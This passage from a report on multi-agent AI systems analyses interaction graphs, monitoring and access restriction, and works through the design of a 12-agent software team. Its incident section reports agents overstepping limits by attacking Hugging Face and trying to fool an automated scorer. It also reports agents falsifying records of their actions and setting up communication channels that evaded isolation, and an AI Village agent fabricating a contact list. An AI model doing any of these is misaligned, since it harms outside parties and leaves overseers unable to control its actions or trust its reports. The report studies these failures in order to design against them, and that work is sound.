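| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly |

The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. For example, if two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agree 94% of the time. The annotators had first refined the definitions together, so outsiders might agree less. The language model's labels matched the experts' less closely, with a kappa of 0.77.

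The share of failures between agents depends on which failures are counted. The 32.3% includes 13.2 percentage points for cases in which an agent's action didn't match its own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Without these, the share is about 19%. Some failures in the last group could be added, because they involve one agent approving another's bad work. The frameworks mostly ran benchmark tasks on models that are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current deployments.

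### A message board among isolated agents

The clearest case of a mistaken interaction graph comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, the company ran an internal evaluation of how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of its usual safeguards deliberately switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and container. OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated, so the intended graph had no edges.

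METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that all installed software from the same internal package service. The service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, and some agents noticed signs of others in it. On July 8, one of them began leaving messages there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

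In Akhbari's terms, the system permitted no message edges, but the package service was part of the shared state. These terms don't account for messages that travel outside permitted edges.

Anyone who found the board could read it and write on it, so it could connect all 719,400 pairs among 1,200 agents. In practice, the agents developed a loose hierarchy. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to that coordinator. The agents also adopted rules about who owned a shared resource and who could veto a change. These rules didn't always work. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead.

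The agents turned to the board mainly because many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from these. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Difficulty may have had this effect partly because agents that get stuck work for longer, which gives them more time to find the board.

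The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had given each agent a separate task, but METR also found that some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks.

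### How people found the channel

OpenAI's staff saw agents using the package service to communicate well before the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training start to leave notes for each other in the package service |
| May 26 | An internal team observes an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
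| June 27 | After a security alert, responders trace the activity to an evaluation that is using the service as a message board; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent traffic makes the service unavailable; OpenAI discovers that someone has gained administrator access and replaces the service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents set up new message boards |
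| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert about different activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model was behind it. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents, and shut them out a week before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI did so when it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

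Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The responders treated the problem as a security flaw in one service. They fixed the flaw, but the agents still shared a service, and some were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first new runs.

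The investigators also couldn't fully trust the agents' records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record of an action differ from what happened. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements appear to conflict, though they may refer to different logs. The difference matters because a monitor that reads a false record can approve a bad run even if its rules are perfect.

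### Why the assumption of isolation mattered

If agents are isolated, a supervisor can study them one at a time. No agent can pass on a discovery, so harm that requires several agents to cooperate can't occur. These conclusions no longer hold if an unplanned communication channel appears, however carefully each agent was tested.

As an illustration, suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An isolated agent has to make all three itself, and its chance of doing so is one in a million. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.12%. If the same agents can share discoveries, only one agent needs to make each discovery, and the probability of success rises above 99.99% even though no agent has become more capable.

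The real attack partly followed this pattern. One agent found working credentials and a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced the method and shared it, and a third gained deeper access. METR judges that a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a very long time, probably couldn't have reached several of the milestones the group reached in its wider effort to cheat.

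Agents also influenced each other's decisions to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. METR says they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but wanted to help their peers and thought the results would be useful. A test of how often an isolated agent attacks an outside company would not have detected this influence.

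Removing every communication channel wouldn't have made the agents statistically independent. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, so they were likely to have similar ideas in similar situations. At least two seem to have invented personal mailboxes separately, and there was a message board before the main one. A supervisor who treats 1,200 copies as 1,200 independent trials will underestimate how often many of them do the same wrong thing.

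Training may have made the agents more likely to look for a way to communicate. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this habit carried over to runs without the tool. In one of the main model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

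Sharing information can make a team's planning problem much easier, as the results on information structures showed, and this also applies when the team is working against its supervisor's wishes. The message board let agents avoid repeating each other's work and divide up the rest, as a well-designed shared log would.

### Who wrote these accounts, and what they leave out

Anthropic, Cursor and Sumner all describe their own work and benefit if readers think agents are useful. Their accounts are probably most reliable where they admit problems, as when Cursor says that twenty agents did the work of two or three.

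METR's inquiry is more independent, but it also relied on OpenAI. Three investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, supplied the data and could redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

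The investigators also couldn't read most of the evidence themselves, because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all. METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR saw no sign that the reviewing agents lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

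The cases are also far from a random sample. Companies tend to publish projects that went well, and an intrusion at another company is hard to conceal. Few reports cover teams that fail in ordinary ways or run for months without trouble. These accounts therefore can't show how often isolated agents find a way to communicate, or how often that contact causes harm.

None of the accounts has a proper comparison group either. Nobody ported Bun a second time with a different division of work, and OpenAI didn't run the same evaluation with a separate package service for each agent. That run could show how much of the attack the agents would have carried out without the message board.

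## Using these results to design a deployment

Suppose a company wants 12 AI agents to handle changes to its software. The company and its numbers are invented, but a real team could follow the same steps.

- Agent 1 turns requests from customers and staff into tickets.
- Agent 2 plans the work and assigns it.
- Agents 3 and 4 write the web shop, and agent 5 tests it.
- Agents 6 and 7 write the payment system, and agent 8 tests it.
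- Agent 9 writes the sales-reporting software, and agent 10 tests it.
- Agent 11 combines the tested versions into a release.
- Agent 12 installs the release on the live servers.

### Finding the edges

The planned messages follow the order of the work. Agent 1 writes to agent 2, which writes to the five agents that write code. Those five write to their testers, the testers write to agent 11, and agent 11 writes to agent 12. This plan has 15 channels, and the three products look almost separate in it.

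Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count shared files, and any other channel through which one agent affects another, as links. They describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it.

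The company therefore lists everything that two or more agents can change or use up:

| Shared item | Agents it joins | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap for models and tools | All 12 | 66 |
| Code repository | 3–11 | 36 |
| Package cache that agents can write to | 3–10 | 28 |
| Credential for the live servers | 5, 8, 10, 11, 12 | 10 |
| Payment functions that the web shop calls | 3, 4 and 5 with 6 and 7 | 6 |
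| Test server | 5, 8, 10 | 3 |

The spending cap alone connects every pair of the 12 agents, so the interaction graph has all 66 possible edges. A more useful drawing has a node for each shared item, with a line to every agent that can use it. The cap then needs 12 lines instead of 66, and the drawing shows which shared items connect each pair.

To find out what joins the three products, the company can delete nodes from this drawing until no path connects one product to another. It has to delete all six shared items, as well as agents 2 and 11.

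### Removing edges by restricting access

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends *least privilege*, which means giving each agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. Taking away access removes edges from the graph. The table shows the effect of making six changes one after another.

| Change | Edges left | Induced width |
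|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 11 |
| Give each agent its own spending allowance | 46 | 8 |
| Split the repository by product | 41 | 7 |
| Make the package cache read-only | 29 | 5 |
| Fix the payment interface | 23 | 4 |
| Give the live-server credential only to agent 12 | 20 | 3 |
| Give each product its own test server | 17 | 3 |

After the repository split, agent 11 takes only the versions that testers send it. With a fixed interface, agents 6 and 7 can rewrite the code behind the payment functions but need approval to change what the functions accept or return.

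Splitting the repository alone would gain a company very little. An edge disappears only when nothing connects the two agents any more, and the split removes only five edges because agents 3 to 10 can still affect each other through the package cache.

The company also has to enforce these limits in software. IMDA advises blocking access to a tool rather than instructing an agent not to use it.

The widths apply when the company scores each product separately. If it rewards only a release in which everything works, the reward depends on all 12 agents and the width stays at 11, unless the reward splits in some other way.

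Of the 17 remaining edges, 15 are the planned message channels. The other two connect agents 3 and 4 and agents 6 and 7, because each pair still writes to the same product's repository. Agents 2 and 11 still connect the products because they assign and combine the work.

### Choosing which agents to watch

To see every message, the company has to watch at least one end of every channel, as in the vertex-cover task described earlier. The fewest agents that can do this form a *minimum vertex cover*, whose size depends heavily on the communication topology. For 12 agents:

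| Topology | Channels | Fewest agents to watch | If the worst-placed agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 11 | 6 | The others split into two groups |
| Star | 11 | 1 | The other 11 lose all contact |
| Ring | 12 | 6 | The others stay connected |
| Mesh (a channel between every pair) | 66 | 11 | The others stay connected |

In the chain, the channels 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–10 and 11–12 have no agents in common, so the company must watch at least six agents. Watching every second agent is enough. The ring also needs six, for the same reason. In the mesh, any two unwatched agents could talk to each other unseen, so at most one agent can go unwatched.

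In the star, only the hub needs to be watched, but everything then depends on it. If each of the other 11 agents sends it 2,000 tokens per round, the hub has to read 22,000 tokens per round, or 1.1 million over fifty rounds, while an agent in a ring would read 4,000 per round. The hub may also have to merge 11 results whose value depends on all of them together, and in that case a star-shaped graph doesn't reduce the work of planning.

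Watching one agent instead of six doesn't reduce the number of messages to read. If every channel carries 100 messages a day, the single monitor in a star receives 1,100 a day, the same total as the six monitors in a chain.

The company's own design falls between these cases. Watching agents 2, 5, 8, 10 and 11 covers all 15 message channels. Covering the two repository edges as well would take seven agents, so logging changes to the repositories directly is simpler. All these counts depend on accurate records, and the transcripts METR examined after the Hugging Face incident weren't always accurate.

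### Contracts and human approval

Contracts between agents belong on the edges where work passes from one group to another, so that checks on each group can add up to a guarantee about the whole team. The company needs three:

- Every version a tester sends to agent 11 belongs to that tester's product and has passed its tests.
- Every release that agent 11 sends to agent 12 contains only such versions.
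- Agent 12 installs only releases that a person has approved.

Ordinary software can check all three if agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a travel assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and the class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. If the request had been a form, software would have detected the empty fields and stopped the booking.

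A form doesn't guarantee that both agents understand a field the same way, though, and a test result is only as reliable as the test. Using a different model for the testers may help, but perhaps not much. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of over 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. In this design, a person should approve each release, each change to the payment interface and each new access right. Approving every change would be impractical, because if the agents make 60 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, a day's reviews would take ten hours.

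The software company Dayos is stricter, according to a case study that IMDA includes. It lets an agent resolve about 60% of its internal IT tickets alone and requires an engineer's approval for another 30%. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

Approval also loses its value if reviewers stop paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's action and how quickly they respond. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If no reviewer is available, the action should not go ahead.

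### Checking the graph while the agents run

The company's guarantees depend on the list of 17 edges being complete, so the company has to check the list against what the agents do. Each agent needs its own identity and credentials so that the repository servers, package cache and network can record which agent wrote or read each item. Whenever one agent reads something that another wrote, monitoring software can check whether the list allows that connection.

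IMDA and Reid and colleagues also recommend *taint tracing*, which follows data from its source through a system. If text labelled as payment data turns up in the web shop's repository without arriving by a permitted route, there is probably an unplanned channel. But tracing can miss an agent that restates an idea in new words without the label, or signals through the timing of its actions. These checks can therefore show that the graph is wrong, but can't prove that it is complete.

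Suppose a configuration error makes the package cache writable again. The graph goes from 17 edges to 38, and its induced width from 3 to 7. A sensible response would be to:

1. Block the channel and save its contents and logs.
2. Pause every agent that could have used it, along with any sub-agents they have started.
3. Add the new edges to the graph, and stop relying on tests or proofs that assumed the groups were separate.
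4. Recheck every release made since the channel opened, and undo any that are unsafe.
5. Look for other services with the same weakness.
6. Have a person decide whether to close the channel permanently or keep it as a monitored edge, and when to restart the agents.

Software has to carry out the first two steps because people may be too slow. The fifth step matters because agents may find another channel after one is closed, as they did before the Hugging Face attack.

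Pausing agents 3 to 10 would stop all development, which would be very disruptive if the alarm were false. The company could respond more mildly to a single unexpected read than to repeated writes that other agents then act on.

### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance supports many of these measures. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe collection. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources also commissioned their employer, the Gradient Institute, to write the 2026 report, and released it as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication.

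The 2026 report divides deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation controls every agent; in the second, several organisations share a set of rules; and in the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The 12-agent team seems to belong to the first tier, but Reid and colleagues warn that a system can leave this tier without its owner noticing. If a customer uses an agent to write requests, agent 1 is connected to an agent the company doesn't control, and the graph has an edge that the company can inspect from only one end.

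Industry representatives said in interviews that companies rarely connect agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that start sub-agents. Agents are more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars or code. For many companies, a list of the items their agents share may therefore be more useful than a diagram of messages.

IMDA describes three common structures: agents working in sequence, a supervisor that calls on specialists, and a "swarm" of agents working in parallel and handing tasks to each other. It says no structure is right for every task. Its advice includes limiting shared memory and having agents communicate through structured formats. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

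This advice doesn't draw on the computational results. IMDA's sections on risks, permissions and technical controls mention that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when agents work together. Reid and colleagues' chapter on systems under one organisation notes that the number of states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, but neither discussion uses complexity classes, induced width or the theory of information structures. The guidance explains why a company should restrict access, but the company can't use it to calculate how little splitting the repository achieves while the package cache stays writable.

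Some of the tools this design needs are still research goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists work the foundation wants to fund, including ways to detect collusion, trace failures to particular agents or interactions, and show supervisors how a population of agents is connected. The foundation also wants research on circuit breakers, limits on how fast agents can act, and what information to reveal to which agents. The last topic concerns information structure, though the foundation frames it as a way to promote cooperation rather than to make planning easier.

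### Building from deliberately limited agents

In the preprint *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose limiting the agents as well as the connections between them. They call an agent *bounded* for a set of goals if limits on its information, design, resources or possible actions keep it from achieving all of them perfectly. For example, a calculator is excellent at arithmetic but can't prove theorems. They argue that developers should combine specialised, bounded agents instead of relying on one highly capable model.

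Each agent would have a clear scope, with rules for what it can see and do, what it accepts and returns, and how others can check its work. Hyland and colleagues apply the same principle to orchestrators. If coordination requires a very capable agent with access to everything, the system again depends on one powerful agent. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow duties, having several check each other, and referring safety-critical decisions to people. This supports keeping the planner and the integrator separate in the 12-agent team.

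Limiting each agent's powers doesn't automatically limit the team's. Hyland and colleagues warn against giving one agent access to private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted external communication at once. The company's design divides similar powers among several agents. Agent 1 reads untrusted requests, agents 6 and 7 may handle payment data, and agent 12 can change the live servers. But a path still runs from agent 1 through agents 2, 6, 8 and 11 to agent 12. A malicious instruction in a customer's request could travel along this path if each agent passes on free text, so the contracts have to limit what the agents pass on.

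A group of agents can do things that none of its members can do alone. Hyland and colleagues see this as an advantage, but it is also a risk, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A company therefore needs to test the abilities of the whole group, including what its agents could do if they found an unplanned channel.

The proposal is also at an early stage. Hyland and colleagues say that researchers still need a formal account of which limits produce which abilities, so a developer can't yet look up how to make an agent good at writing code but bad at deceiving people. They accept that bounded agents offer less general capability for the same computing power and consider this a trade-off well worth making, though they don't claim that such systems are better in every situation.

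### Objections to restricting the graph

The graph can change during a run as agents start sub-agents or gain access to new tools, so a diagram of it may go out of date. Rather than rely on the diagram, the company can set rules that hold however many agents there are. For example, a sub-agent might get only part of its parent's access, share its parent's allowance and shut down when its parent does.

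Suppose agent 3 starts four sub-agents. If all four can write to the web shop's repository, the graph grows from 17 edges to 35 and its width from 3 to 6. If each works in a private copy and returns its result only to agent 3, the graph gains four edges and its width stays at 3, as long as agent 3 can judge each result separately. In both cases the sub-agents have no direct connection to the payment system.

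Restrictions can also make a team less useful. IMDA describes 26 agents at the company Stability Solutions that work across almost all of its functions and have access to as much information as possible. If the engineers plan an upgrade, these agents can warn them about a marketing campaign scheduled for the same time. Separate allowances can also leave one agent without money while another has plenty.

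There is also a theoretical reason to be careful, because agents that share information can be much easier to plan for. The company should therefore restrict writing more than reading. A shared log that every agent can read but only trusted software can write to gives agents information without letting them change each other's files. Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's cases, similarly reads files without approval by default but asks before it edits them, runs commands or uses the network.

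However, letting agents read sensitive data is risky. Reid and colleagues cite a test in which agents summarised meetings between several parties and leaked private information in about 40% of cases, even when explicitly told to protect it. So a log that all 12 agents can read shouldn't contain customers' payment details.

Worst-case bounds may be poor predictors of how a real team performs. Language-model agents have far too many possible policies to list, so the company can't tell from a width of 3 how long planning will take or whether the agents will do good work. The width is more useful for comparing designs, and the company should test whether the design that looks better by this measure helps in practice. It could run the same tickets before and after a change and compare conflicts, failed builds and token use. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a sandbox,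 adding complexity gradually, and introducing faults such as missing agents or corrupted messages.

These tests need enough runs, because agents don't behave the same way every time. If conflicts fall from 10 in 50 tickets to 5 in 50, the difference could easily be chance, but a fall from 100 in 500 to 50 in 500 would be convincing.

Some restrictions are worthwhile even if the bounds predict nothing about planning. For example, moving the live-server credential to agent 12 reduces the number of agents that can directly install software on the live servers from five to one.
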